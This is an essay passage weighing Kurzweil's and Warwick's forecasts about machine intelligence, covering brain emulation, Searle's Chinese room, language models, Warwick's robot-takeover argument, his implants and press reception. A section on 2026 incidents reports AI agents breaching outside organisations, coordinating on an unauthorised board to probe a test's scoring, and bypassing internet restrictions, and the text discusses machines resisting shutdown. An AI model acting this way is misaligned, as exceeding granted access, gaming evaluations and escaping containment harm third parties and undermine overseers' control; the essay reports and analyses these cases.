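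This is a good reply to the idea that evolution designed each circuit separately. Kurzweil's usual figures imply about 100 trillion connections in a brain. Twenty-five million bytes is 200 million bits, or one bit for every 500,000 connections, so the genome can't contain a list of them. But Allen and Greaves said that both evolution and experience refine the circuits, and an adult brain contains whatever it has learned. The small genome therefore makes it more plausible that someone could build a machine that learns as a child does, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to copy an adult brain.

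A short recipe can also take a long time to understand. Biologists have had the sequence of the human genome for more than twenty years, and they still can't tell from it how the brain learns.

Cannon (2011) rejected the demand for understanding altogether in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had answered this in their fourth step, where they argued that a wiring diagram alone does not show how each part behaves. They were probably right about brains, but Cannon's more general point, that people can build a machine without understanding how it thinks, has held up better.

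### Did Kurzweil have an argument for the software?

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, had made a more modest objection in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), that Kurzweil gave no argument for the software. He argued that anyone who forecasts human-level AI has to give some reason to expect the right programs by the stated date, and that a chart of computing power is not such a reason. If he is right, Kurzweil has not justified his date, though it may still turn out to be right. Allen and Greaves needed much more evidence because they wanted to show that Kurzweil was wrong.

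Kurzweil had answered similar complaints before McDermott's paper appeared. One answer was that programmers would at least learn what to write by reverse engineering the brain. He gave another in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thought software was too poor to keep up with hardware. Kurzweil's example was speech recognition. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognized 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not handle continuous speech. By the time of his reply, a far better program cost $50.

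The example shows that software can improve quickly, but speech recognition was already a well-defined task, with recordings to learn from and an error rate to reduce. Nobody in 2001 could have drawn a similar curve for general intelligence, because no program had enough of it to measure. Part of the improvement also came from faster computers, which could run more demanding programs, so it is hard to treat software progress as a separate trend.

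In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave Kurzweil qualified support against McDermott. He praised Kurzweil for working out "one particular plausible scenario", in which human-level AI arrives first through emulation of the human brain. Calling a scenario plausible is a much weaker claim than predicting when it will happen, and other scenarios might come first.

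### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle was willing to grant Kurzweil all the software he wanted, but objected that running a program, however good, is not the same as understanding anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces the argument to 1980. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols, follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that no computer understands Chinese just by running the program.

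In his review of Kurzweil, Searle applied his Chinese room argument to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions per second. It scored the position at the end of each line of moves, using about 8,000 factors according to IBM, and chose the move that led to the best score. Searle argued that a man with a suitable rule book could win games in the same way without knowing that the symbols he was handling stood for chess pieces.

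The argument has three premises:

- A program works only by manipulating symbols according to their form.
- Understanding requires a grasp of what the symbols mean.
- Manipulating symbols by their form is never enough to supply their meaning.

The room is meant to make the last premise convincing. Searle also claims that brains cause consciousness through specific biological processes, and that a simulation of a process does not have the same effects, just as a perfect computer simulation of the stomach would not digest a pizza.

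Kurzweil replied that the man is only one component, like the central processor in a computer. The understanding belongs to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. In a later reply, excerpted in *RE: Tech Review contra Kurzweil and self as software* (Angelica, 2001), he argued that if meaningless parts rule out understanding, then Searle has shown that the human brain understands nothing either.

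Searle answered that the whole computer has no more means of getting from symbols to meanings than the man in the Chinese room has. Kurzweil's example of neurons shows that a system can understand even when none of its parts do, so the room might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. But the example doesn't show that the room does understand it.

Kurzweil said of the stomach that he was proposing a "functionally equivalent re-creation", and that a well-designed artificial stomach would digest the pizza. Searle thought the phrase ambiguous, because a calculator is equivalent to a person in the answers it produces but not in the conscious thoughts a person has while working them out. They disagree about which kind of process thinking is. Kurzweil thinks the mind is like calculation, which produces a real answer even when simulated, while Searle thinks consciousness is like digestion,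 which produces no digested food when simulated.

Searle pointed out that an ordinary symbol-manipulating computer can carry out any computation that a neural network can. His argument therefore applies to neural networks, including those behind modern chatbots, just as it did to Deep Blue.

Even if the argument is sound, it sets no limit on what machines can do. Searle said so himself, and assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted. Armstrong and colleagues include his 1980 paper among five famous AI predictions, but it doesn't imply that computers will fail at any particular task. It is also consistent with Kurzweil's forecast that machines will claim to be conscious and that most people will believe them. Searle remarked that he could already program his computer to print "I am conscious".

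The argument matters far more for uploading. Someone who replaces their brain with a program hopes to go on having experiences. If Searle is right, the program alone cannot guarantee any, and the person may have died and left behind a good imitation. Searle thinks conscious machines may be possible, because some other material might do what neurons do. He says the first step would be to find out how the brain produces consciousness. Kurzweil also wanted to study the brain, but Searle complained that Kurzweil's book had almost nothing about how the brain works.

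### How language models were actually built

The AI systems that have come closest to what Kurzweil described are *large language models*, neural networks that learn to produce text. In the main stage of training, a program feeds the network a passage, has it estimate the next word or piece of a word, and adjusts the strengths of its connections to make the correct one slightly more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words, on thousands of chips. Developers then train the model further with examples of good answers and rewards for correct ones. Most of these models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers developed for translating between languages, without scanning a brain, and published in 2017.

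| Kurzweil's account | Language models |
|---|---|
| Very large amounts of computing | Yes, and more computing has generally produced better models |
| Neural networks that learn from examples | Yes |
| An education from reading the web | Yes, though developers train all levels of the network together |
| Software that others can copy in minutes | Yes, by copying the whole network |
| Exact tools such as Wolfram\|Alpha alongside the network | Yes, many chatbots can use calculators and search engines |
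| Evolutionary algorithms | Only a minor part |
| Principles from scanned and decoded brain regions | No |

Evolutionary algorithms lost out to a faster method. The standard training procedure calculates, for every connection, whether a slightly higher or lower strength would reduce the error. An evolutionary algorithm has to try random changes and see which ones help, which is too slow for a network with billions of connections.

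Neural networks are partly based on the brain. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the first artificial neuron in 1943 as a simplified model of a real one, and later designers borrowed further ideas from research on vision. But these ideas were rough, most were decades old, and none required the detailed brain scanning that Kurzweil was counting on.

Kurzweil deserves credit for betting that a machine could learn by reading. When he joined Google, he planned to give a fairly simple brain model huge computing resources and as much data as possible, according to *Why Ray Kurzweil's Google Project May Be Doomed To Fail*, a post by moon_unit2 on the technology site Slashdot. Boris Katz, who works on language at MIT, objected that human intelligence comes from a lifetime of experiencing the world and that processing raw information would miss this. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor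 had bet against Kurzweil on similar grounds. Language models still lack that experience, but they have learned far more from text than Katz's objection would suggest.

Allen and Greaves's argument has held up less well for AI than for the brain. Neuroscientists still have no detailed account of how the brain thinks, so the complexity brake may well be real. But engineers avoided it by designing systems from scratch, and a chatbot can now easily explain why a tightrope walker needs good balance. Developers don't understand in detail how their models reach answers, either. Kurzweil had already accepted this about Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He wrote that a person would need centuries to fully analyse how it handled a single three-second question.

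In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil treats the success of neural networks as confirmation of his approach. He presents deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as a way of re-creating the powers of the neocortex, and says it came late because the necessary computing was too expensive until the 2010s. His explanation of the delay is convincing, since researchers had experimented with neural networks since the 1950s and cheap computing made the old idea work. It even suggests that Kurzweil underrated the growth in computing power, the trend he emphasised most, because computing power and data produced much of the progress he had expected from brain science. His comparison with the neocortex is weaker. Deep networks and the neocortex both have layers, but the designers of the transformer did not derive it from his theory, and he could have said much the same about almost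 any layered network that learned well.

Kurzweil's larger goal still depends on neuroscience, however. *The Prophet*, The New Republic's review of the book, notes that a thinking machine was for him "always a mile marker, not an endgame". He wants people to merge with the machines, and language models help little with the hardest part of that. To add artificial layers to a living neocortex, engineers must know what its signals mean, and to upload a person they would have to copy a brain. The complexity brake could therefore still delay what he predicts for the 2030s and 2045, even if machines reach human level by 2029.

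## What did Warwick warn of, and has any of it happened?

Warwick set out his warning at length in *March of the Machines*. The day after the book came out, he published a short version, *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997), in Times Higher Education. His warning doesn't depend on copying the brain or on whether a machine can really understand anything.

### The argument

The book and the essay together make an argument with four premises:

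1. People dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and not because they are stronger or faster.
2. Machine intelligence has no ceiling comparable to the limits of the human brain, so machines will become more intelligent than people.
3. People will give intelligent machines control of important systems, for commercial and military advantage, and will then be unable to take it back.
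4. Machines that are more intelligent than people, and have this control, will dominate people as people now dominate other animals.

Warwick supports the second premise by pointing to advantages that machines already have. In Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), he lists arithmetic, speed, memory and logic, and adds that machines can sense ultrasound, infrared and X-rays. In Interalia Magazine's *Cyborgs and I*, he says that human brains are all of a similar size and may grow only gradually through evolution. Engineers can add hardware to a machine, or connect it to others, whenever they like.

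The essay is most specific about the third premise. An intelligent network with no physical power could at most take over banking, the stock exchange and trade, which Warwick seems to regard as the mild case. He then imagines an automatic defence system that answers an attack with missiles or pilotless aircraft. If such a system were intelligent, it might decide to fire first, especially if the enemy had one too, and the side with the more intelligent system would win.

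Warwick's claim is mostly that people would depend on a machine too much to switch it off, even if the switch worked. He says that a country that switched off its defences in a war would be very vulnerable, and he asks readers to imagine trying to switch off the internet. He made the same point about the computers that run the stock market in Swain's (1998) profile of him, *The latest in silicon implants*, and about networked AI years later in DevStyleR's *What does it mean to be the world's first cybernetic man?*

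The four premises do not include a motive, and a very intelligent machine could have no interest in ruling anyone. According to *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of the book's revised edition in the journal Kybernetes, Warwick expects the threat to come from machines that are given, or evolve, a goal of self-preservation. Networks that trade on the stock market are candidates because they pursue goals too fast for people to check each step. Cruise missiles are also candidates because they work better if they can avoid being destroyed. Self-modifying machines that acquire a will to survive are also more likely to resist being switched off.

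Warwick's essay also contains a good counterexample to the idea that intelligence is enough for domination. If someone were born with a thousand times the normal brainpower, he writes, other people could probably end the threat by dropping that person into the Thames one night. A far more intelligent being is therefore no great danger if it is alone and controls nothing. The machines in his argument are dangerous because people will have given them control of weapons and markets, so the third premise is the most important of the four.

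### The dates he gave

The date people associate with Warwick comes from the book's second chapter, "In the Year 2050". Jim Fehlinger posted extracts from the revised edition to a mailing list in 1999. In them, machines keep people as labourers in camps with just enough heat to keep them alive. The machines have castrated the labourers and altered their brains to remove anger and abstract thought. Labourers start at age 12, work almost 16 hours a day and usually go to the incinerator at 27 or 28. A few wild humans live underground to avoid poison gas. The machines can run the world, but they still need the labourers to climb into awkward places and work on rough ground, which robots did badly in the 1990s.

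Andrew describes the chapter as a worst case, so 2050 is at least as much the setting of a story as a forecast. But Marshall's *in half century computers rule world* reported a prediction that people could be at the mercy of computers by then.

Warwick gave other audiences different dates. *Machines 'could take over planet'* (Connor, 1995) reported that in September 1995 he told the British Association, which promotes science to the public, that a computer would match some human thinking abilities within 50 years. He thought a more intelligent form of life might start to displace people before 2100. Tech Monitor, relying on the Daily Telegraph, reported a talk to the same body, perhaps the same talk, in which he predicted robots as intelligent as people in 15 years. "We're all right for the next 10 years," Warwick told Reuters in November 1996, in a story that John Blanco-Losada copied to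 a mailing list, but he thought there could be apocalyptic consequences after 15 to 20.

| When | What he or his publisher said | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| September 1995 | A computer matches some human thinking abilities within 50 years | By 2045 |
| September 1995 | A takeover could begin by the end of the next century | By 2100 |
| Mid-1990s | Robots could be as intelligent as people within 15 years | About 2010 |
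| November 1996 | Worrying after 10 years, perhaps apocalyptic after 15 to 20 | 2006, then 2011–2016 |
| March 1997, essay | Machines reach a comparable level in the "not too distant future" | None |
| 1997, publisher | Robots could be as intelligent as people in 10 years | 2007 |
| 1997, publisher | Robots with a cat's brainpower within 5 years, and more intelligent than people in 10 to 50 | 2002, then 2007–2047 |
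| 1997, book | Machines dominate people, in the worst case | 2050 |
| 1999 | Computer brains have roughly human power, or more, in 20 to 30 years | 2019–2029 |
| 2013 | A robot with a brain the size of a human one, in perhaps 10 to 15 years | 2023–2028 |

Some of these dates differ because some are for machines matching people and others are for machines taking over from them. That can't explain all of the spread, since the dates for human-level machines alone run from 2007 to 2047. The early dates were wrong. Nobody had a robot as intelligent as a person in 2007 or 2010, and no machine apocalypse had followed by 2016. Warwick usually said "could", so it is hard to show that his predictions were false, but for the same reason readers learned little from the dates.

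The range Warwick gave Salon in 1999 ends in the same year as Kurzweil's forecast. But "roughly the same power" might refer only to computing speed, for which Kurzweil had a separate, earlier date.

Warwick later became more careful about dates. When BBVA OpenMind reminded him in 2019 of his estimate from 2013, he offered no new year. He answered that nobody had yet built a brain the size of a human one, but that commercial AI had advanced tremendously. He also said that once AI reached the human level, it would be far ahead within a few years. The Engineer's *Cyborg pioneer Professor Kevin Warwick* called his answer about the date "somewhat evasive", but Warwick insisted that the danger was real.

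### What the Reading robots could do

Warwick's own evidence came from the Seven Dwarfs, a group of three-wheeled robots that each stood about six inches high and weighed about 600 grams. *Behaviour and learning in completely autonomous mobile robots* (Warwick, Kelly and colleagues, 1995) emphasises that the robots ran without a power cable, an outside computer or radio control. It puts the word "intelligent" in quotation marks.

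Goldbaum's *Robot Teachers* describes the transatlantic lesson of November 1996 between a robot called Bashful in Reading and another called Happy in Buffalo. Each had four ultrasonic sensors that measured distance by echoes, as a bat does. The programmers had given them two rules: going forward was good, and so was moving away from objects. The robots had to learn by trial and error how to satisfy both.

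What Bashful had learned went by radio to a computer in Reading and then over the internet to Happy. Happy stood still while the data arrived, moved erratically at first, and soon avoided the cardboard wall around it. At one point it began bumping into the wall, possibly because the floor was slippery or its wheels were dusty, and moments later it slowed down. The robots also swapped roles. Switching a robot off erased everything it had learned from the other one.

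Other versions could find a recharging station or follow a leader that had already learned to avoid walls. The group also tried imitating natural evolution, with the robots improving over several generations.

Warwick called the internet experiment a "major breakthrough for machinekind". Mohammed Safiuddin, the professor in charge of explaining it in Buffalo, called it "a very simple form of intelligence", which seems about right. The robots did show that a machine can learn behaviour its programmers haven't written out step by step and pass it to another machine in moments. Both abilities are advantages over people, who each have to learn to walk for themselves.

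But the robots learned only how to pursue two aims that people had chosen for them. Salon quotes Warwick as saying that they "aren't just programmed to do what you want them to do", but that is true only of their movements. In his argument, machines are motivated by an interest in their own survival. A robot built to look for a charger is weak evidence that machines will develop that interest themselves.

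The comparison with animals is weaker still. The publisher's description of Warwick's 1997 hardback credits him with robots that had the brainpower of a wasp. A real wasp can fly, find its way back to a nest and feed its young, so the comparison presumably refers to the amount of processing, not what the robots could do. The description goes on to the cat and then the human being but gives no scale for measuring all three. Without one, nobody can say how far the Dwarfs had come or how quickly they were advancing.

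Warwick accepted that his robots were very far from machines that could challenge people. Andrew thinks he still underestimated how much more flexible living things are. But Andrew also defends the work, because someone who builds a physical robot has to deal with dust and slippery floors, which a computer simulation can leave out. A larger Reading robot, Rogerr, illustrates both points. It was meant to follow Warwick around a half-marathon in Bracknell by tracking an infrared signal from a pack on his waist. When the race began, it set off in the opposite direction and fell over a kerb. Swain reports that infrared rays from the sun had confused it.

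Developers built today's language models by training them on text, not by following Warwick's route from robot wasps to robot cats. The Dwarfs were therefore a poor guide to when machines would reach a given level of intelligence, but this doesn't refute the second premise, which is about how far machine intelligence can go.

### Does intelligence bring domination?

Andrew found most of the book sympathetic, but he noticed that Warwick usually equates intelligence with the power to dominate. This makes the first and fourth premises true by definition. The second premise, that machines will become more intelligent than people, then means that they will become more able to dominate people, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

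If intelligence instead means speed, memory and skill at solving problems, the second premise is now quite plausible, and much of it was true in 1997. But the fourth premise then needs evidence, because many people are brilliant or powerful without being both. Warwick's argument is persuasive partly because "intelligence" can switch from one meaning to the other between premises.

Three years later, in *QI: The Quest for Intelligence*, Warwick proposed a definition that avoids the circularity. He treated intelligence as subjective and many-dimensional, and devised a "hypersphere" test that people could adapt to their own idea of what matters, according to Times Higher Education. This is a sensible way to compare a bat, a person and a computer, each of which is better than the others at something. But it complicates his warning, because a machine could be ahead of people on some dimensions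 and behind on others, so "more intelligent than people" no longer has one clear meaning. Warwick would have to say which dimensions lead to power. In the same book he wrote that "the sword of life is intelligence", which again treats intelligence as a single thing.

V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, who discussed the book in the journal *Human Physiology* in 2000, called Warwick's prediction of a robot rebellion "grossly exaggerated". They rejected the comparison between people and machines altogether, and regarded machines as man-made human organs that extend what people can do. They argued that if some machines rebelled, people could use others against them. They also expected programmers to give AI systems human goals, and thought the few systems that went wrong would be no worse a problem than dangerous people.

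Andrew makes a similar point more carefully, arguing that Warwick should consider a contest between a breakaway group of machines and people with all their loyal machines. A takeover then looks much less likely, because any improvement in machines also helps the people defending themselves.

This is probably the best objection to the argument, but it assumes that enough of the machines keep doing what people want. Warwick denied that people could count on this. He told Salon that computer scientists who think people can always determine what their machines will do have their "head in the sand". Machines from the same maker may also share a fault and could all fail at once, whereas human criminals rarely all act together. And in his example of the two defence systems, people on both sides could lose control of the war even if each side's machines did exactly what their owners wanted, which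 is to win.

Mark Bishop, an AI researcher who once worked under Warwick at Reading, agrees with him about the danger but disagrees about machine minds. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* he gives three arguments that computers will never have all the faculties of a human mind. The first is Searle's Chinese room argument. The second is his own, that if a robot were conscious because it ran a program, consciousness would have to be everywhere, even in a cup of tea. The third is the mathematician Roger Penrose's claim that mathematical insight is not a computation.

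Bishop thinks these arguments defeat Warwick's prediction, which he says rests on the belief that a program can reproduce every aspect of the human mind. But Warwick had already written that machines may never think exactly as people do, or be conscious in the same way, and that they could become more intelligent anyway. Bishop's first two arguments concern understanding and consciousness, and Warwick's premises don't require machines to have either. If Penrose's argument is right, it would limit what machines can do in mathematics, but firing a missile doesn't require mathematical insight.

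Bishop's more useful, positive claim is that autonomous weapons are worrying because they are *not* like human minds. Two badly designed systems facing each other could quickly turn a tense situation into a catastrophe without either side intending it. Bishop thus keeps Warwick's third premise and drops the second and fourth. Andrew also expected trouble short of a takeover, a warning less dramatic than Warwick's and much easier to defend. He thought people might use machines in their own wars, ignore harmful side effects because the benefits come sooner, or depend on a system until an unforeseen bug stops it.

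### Joining people to machines

Warwick proposed two ways out. The publisher's description of the 1997 hardback mentions an urgent need for the first, an anti-proliferation treaty like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The second, for which he became famous, was to connect human brains to machines so that people would share the machines' advantages. He called this "a race against time".

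Warwick made a modest start in August 1998, when doctors put a glass capsule 23 millimetres long into his arm under general anaesthetic. One attempt to sterilise the device with boiling water had ended in an explosion, so he heated it in an oven and took antibiotics. For nine days antennas around his department picked up its signal, and the computer that worked the doors and lights also said hello to him. Warwick writes in *Cyborg 1.0* that the aim was to find out whether information could pass to and from an implant.

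The capsule had no connection to Warwick's nerves. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microchip Under His Skin* pointed out that a smart card in his jacket pocket would have produced the same effects. Warwick said he came to feel close to the computer, as if they were Siamese twins, but that feeling is little evidence of whether implants can increase intelligence.

The 2002 implant was a much more serious experiment. Surgeons at the Radcliffe Infirmary in Oxford took about two hours to attach the 100 electrodes to the median nerve, which runs down the arm to the hand. Warwick wrote in Times Higher Education's *Don's Diary* (2002) that he knew the operation could permanently damage his left hand. The University of Reading's *Implant to help research into treatment of spinal injuries* (2002) presented the work as medical research, and specialists from the National Spinal Injuries Centre took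 part.

The implant carried signals both ways. *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2003) reports that sensors on an artificial hand measured force and slipping, and that the implant passed this information to Warwick's nerve. Blindfolded, he used it to grip an object with the right amount of force. He also steered an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his own hand. His responses to the stimulation improved considerably during the trial, which suggests that he was learning to use a new kind of signal. The trial lasted from 14 March to 18 June, when the team removed the implant because the connection through his skin was wearing out. They found no infection and no measurable lasting harm.

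Warwick's wife, Irena, had a simpler implant. Before the operation, he had hoped to record and replay emotions and to find out what she was feeling. The actual exchange was closer to Morse code. He told Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* that when she moved her hand three times, he received three pulses.

These are respectable results for one volunteer, and they are relevant to people who have lost a hand or the use of their legs. But they do very little to defend humans against superior machines. Warwick's answer requires implants that improve memory or reasoning, while the 2002 device carried signals about touch and movement. It showed that a nervous system can exchange information with a machine, which is a necessary first step but still far from helping a person think faster.

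Even a perfect implant might not save most people. Warwick told Scientific American that those who refuse implants will be "some sort of subspecies", and compared them to cows. In 2019 he expected people with the technology to use it for financial and political gain. By his fourth premise, enhanced people would dominate everyone else, and ordinary people might not care much whether they were dominated by machines or by enhanced humans. He also told Salon that linking your brain to a computer changes your values and judgment, so it isn't clear that enhanced people would want to protect the rest.

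### The incidents of 2026

The clearest recent evidence about Warwick's warning comes from *AI agents*, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, often by writing and running software. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July.

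METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

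Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. The tests had been set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and announced a pause in other work that let its most capable models use tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

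These incidents mostly bear on the third premise. Companies are building agents that can act without constant supervision because they are worth a lot of money, much as Warwick expected. He was also right that people can't always determine what their machines will do, and that machines in a network can act together in ways their makers did not plan. The July attack is also a problem for Medvedev and Aldasheva, since more than half of the agents in one test took part, and a defender who relied on the rest to stay loyal would have taken a big risk.

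However, the incidents differ from Warwick's account in important ways. He described a gradual surrender of power to machines, but nobody had handed the agents control of Hugging Face. That incident was a failure to confine them. METR's explanation also doesn't involve a will to survive. An interest in how a test is scored was apparently enough, which makes the agents more like Bishop's badly designed systems.

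The off switch didn't fail either. OpenAI moved to contain its agents in July and stopped the training run in September, and it accepted a pause despite the commercial pressure. The difficulty in July was finding out who was behind the attack, which took until a week after it ended. But Warwick's objection to the off switch was about systems that a country can't do without. An experimental agent isn't one, so that part of the third premise remains largely untested.

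The fourth premise is also untested. An agent can break into a company's computers if it is good at that one task, and human criminals do the same without coming to rule anyone. Testing the premise would require machines that had greater general intelligence than people and also controlled things people depend on.

Warwick's date of 2050 is still 24 years away. It will be easy to tell by then whether machines are running labour camps. The milder version of his warning, in which people are "at the mercy of" computers, is much harder to check. Warwick was already suggesting in 1998 that machines had in many ways taken over, and a country whose banks and hospitals stop when a network fails might fit the description even if no machine has goals of its own.

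## How did the press and other scientists receive the claims?

Both men became famous, but fame hurt Warwick's reputation among other researchers far more than it hurt Kurzweil's. British newspapers and broadcasters sought Warwick out between about 1998 and 2002, while AI researchers complained that he misrepresented their field. Kurzweil's critics could be just as harsh about his books, but universities and companies continued to honour and hire him.

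### Warwick in the British press

By 1999, according to Salon, no futurist was more likely than Warwick to appear in British newspapers predicting that computers might conquer the world. The Guardian called his 1998 implant "a stunt in cybernetics", and the Glasgow Herald said he was doing party tricks to raise funds. Reporters still constantly sought him out. The Register's *World's first cyborg* complained that he had not answered the site's four phone calls and two emails in a week when he appeared in the Daily Mail, the Guardian and The Times.

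The actor Gillian Anderson, who played an investigator of the paranormal in *The X-Files*, praised Warwick as "Britain's leading prophet of the robot age". The Royal Institution, a London body that promotes science to the public, then quoted her in a pamphlet about his career, Times Higher Education reported in September 2000.

The American magazine Wired put Warwick on its cover in February 2000. Warwick wrote the article inside, *Cyborg 1.0*, about the implant he had worn. That month, technology journalists launched Kevin Warwick Watch, a website devoted to his claims and publicity.

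The Register began questioning Warwick in November 1999. Its article *Reg jealous of my success, claims Captain Cyborg* (2001) recalled that many cybernetics academics then got in touch, delighted that someone was asking questions. It also reported an effort to remove Warwick from the British Association's list of spokespeople. The Register clearly enjoyed the feud and named few of these academics, so its account should be treated with some caution. Another of its articles, *Captain Cyborg's media monkey business back* (2001), also blamed other journalists, saying the BBC and ZDNet should have known better than to give Warwick space.

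Warwick told the Guardian that most of the media reported his work fairly. He thought that putting himself "out on a limb" had probably made a few people jealous.

### The Christmas Lectures

The dispute became formal when the Royal Institution chose Warwick to give its Christmas Lectures for young people in 2000. Michael Faraday had started the series in 1825, and Channel 4 was to televise Warwick's lectures.

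The committee of Britain's largest society of AI researchers objected to Warwick's predictions in an article by Colton (2000), *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*. Colton called Warwick a "computologer", someone who uses computer science to predict the future as astrologers use astronomy. He applied the same word to Roger Penrose, who thinks computers will never be intelligent, so the committee was objecting to more than Warwick's pessimism. Its members avoided long-term predictions about AI altogether, and by their standard Kurzweil would also have been a computologer.

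Colton also wrote that the implant trivialised important technology such as pacemakers, and that most AI researchers did not share Warwick's views. He was probably right about most researchers, but he cited no survey. He did not, however, expect Warwick to frighten the children with talk of robot slavery. The committee gave no example of anything wrong in the lectures, so its complaint was about the choice of lecturer.

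The Royal Institution received 28 complaints, according to Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000). Its director of operations, Alan Winter, said that a number of them looked remarkably similar and that part of the robotics world "has it in for Kevin". A committee had considered reporting the Institution to the advertising regulator for calling Warwick an AI expert, but decided against it. Warwick replied that the lectures were about exciting people, especially children, about science. Rayner, a parent who attended all of them, agreed. In *A Christmas cheer* (2001), Rayner called them balanced and thought-provoking, and complained that academics always seem to criticise a scientist who reaches a wide audience.

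### Kurzweil's easier reception

Journalists sometimes described each man as either a genius or a madman. The broadcaster Jeremy Paxman said Warwick was "either a visionary or a publicity-mad lunatic", and Fortune headlined its May 2007 profile of Kurzweil "The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth". But Kurzweil could turn his publicity into influence more easily than Warwick could.

Kurzweil has written five national bestsellers, according to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 receives the 2025 Robert A. Muh Alumni Award*. Barry Ptolemy made a documentary about him, *Transcendent Man* (2009). In 2011 TIME ran a cover story called "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", which its later entry on Kurzweil mentions. He sat on the MIT Corporation, the university's governing body, from 2005 to 2012.

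Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University with Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who created the XPRIZE Foundation. Singularity University isn't an accredited university. According to CSQ's profile of Kurzweil, its mission is to teach leaders to apply "exponential technologies" to humanity's great problems. Its students therefore learn to plan around Kurzweil's view of technology.

The same profile connects Kurzweil's job at Google with his writing. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, read *How to Create a Mind* before publication, and the book helped Kurzweil get the resources to try building one. Google announced his appointment in December 2012, and he joined the next month to help computers understand ordinary language.

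Searle, McDermott and Allen attacked Kurzweil's reasoning in print, and the science journalist John Rennie complained that his predictions were too slippery to check. *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, quotes Kurzweil as saying that Stanford held a conference of 1,000 people to discuss his 1999 forecast, and that the general opinion there was that human-level AI would come but would take a hundred years. If his account is accurate, the experts rejected his date but agreed that human-level AI was possible.

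The difference may come partly from the evidence each man offered. Kurzweil published charts and calculations that readers could check for errors, as Luu did. Warwick offered experiments, which other scientists could not judge without seeing the methods and results. He also held a university chair and gave lectures in the name of British science, so AI researchers had more reason to worry that the public would mistake his opinions for theirs.

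### Publicity before results

Green (2002) argued in the BBC article *Why I’m not impressed with Professor Cyborg* that Warwick's fame was a scientific problem. News stories don't set out a hypothesis, method and results as a scientific paper does, so people who knew his work from the news had no good way to assess it.

The public began hearing about Warwick's 2002 implant about a year and a half before scientists could read the journal account. In his Times Higher Education diary in April, the month after the operation, Warwick described his team gathering around the monitor to see whether they would get a signal. He told readers that he would reveal the answer in *I, Cyborg*, which came out that summer. He and his colleagues published their paper in Archives of Neurology in October 2003.

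Warwick's critics could be hasty too. Nick Donaldson, of University College London, said the experiment would contribute nothing to neuroscience, though he granted it was good for the entertainment industry. New Scientist published his comments in *Nerve implant experiment "a gimmick"* on 22 March 2002, eight days after the operation, when he had no published results to judge. The Register had promised to eat its hat if a signal sent to Warwick's arm produced anything but a reflex. Warwick's blindfolded grip test arguably went beyond a reflex, but it didn't replay complicated movements, which was the idea The Register was mocking.

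Green's other complaint was that Warwick exaggerated. Green argued that Warwick could have shown his nerve signals controlling a robot arm from the other side of the office, but flew to New York because it made a better photograph. Green also asked why anyone would expect to transmit moods through the nerves that move the arm.

Warwick's research on television was harder to defend. In August 2000 he told newspapers that watching television could raise a person's IQ, while classical music, orange juice and talking to friends lowered it. A Times Higher Education profile that December repeated without comment his claim that the daytime show *This Morning* did more for IQ than last-minute revision. The Register called the study a farce and pointed out that it publicised his new book, *QI*.

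The Register made a weaker case about Warwick's publications. He claimed more than 300 papers, and its search found fewer than 50. But the count depends on which journals and conferences the index covers, and engineers publish a lot at conferences. In its first article, The Register had accepted that his academic record was excellent and complained only that it could find no papers to support his more futuristic experiments. That was a fairer criticism, because hundreds of papers on control engineering would not show whether an implant could do what he said.

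### Who gains from the forecast

Both men also stood to gain from being believed. According to the German broadcaster DW, corporations, the British government and the European Commission helped pay for Warwick's research, and he sold popular books about the dangers he predicted. Kurzweil's interests are more commercial. According to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he is chief AI officer of Beyond Imagination, a robotics company he co-founded, and he advises Subsense on brain–computer links. Both companies are more attractive to investors who think intelligent robots and enhanced brains are close.

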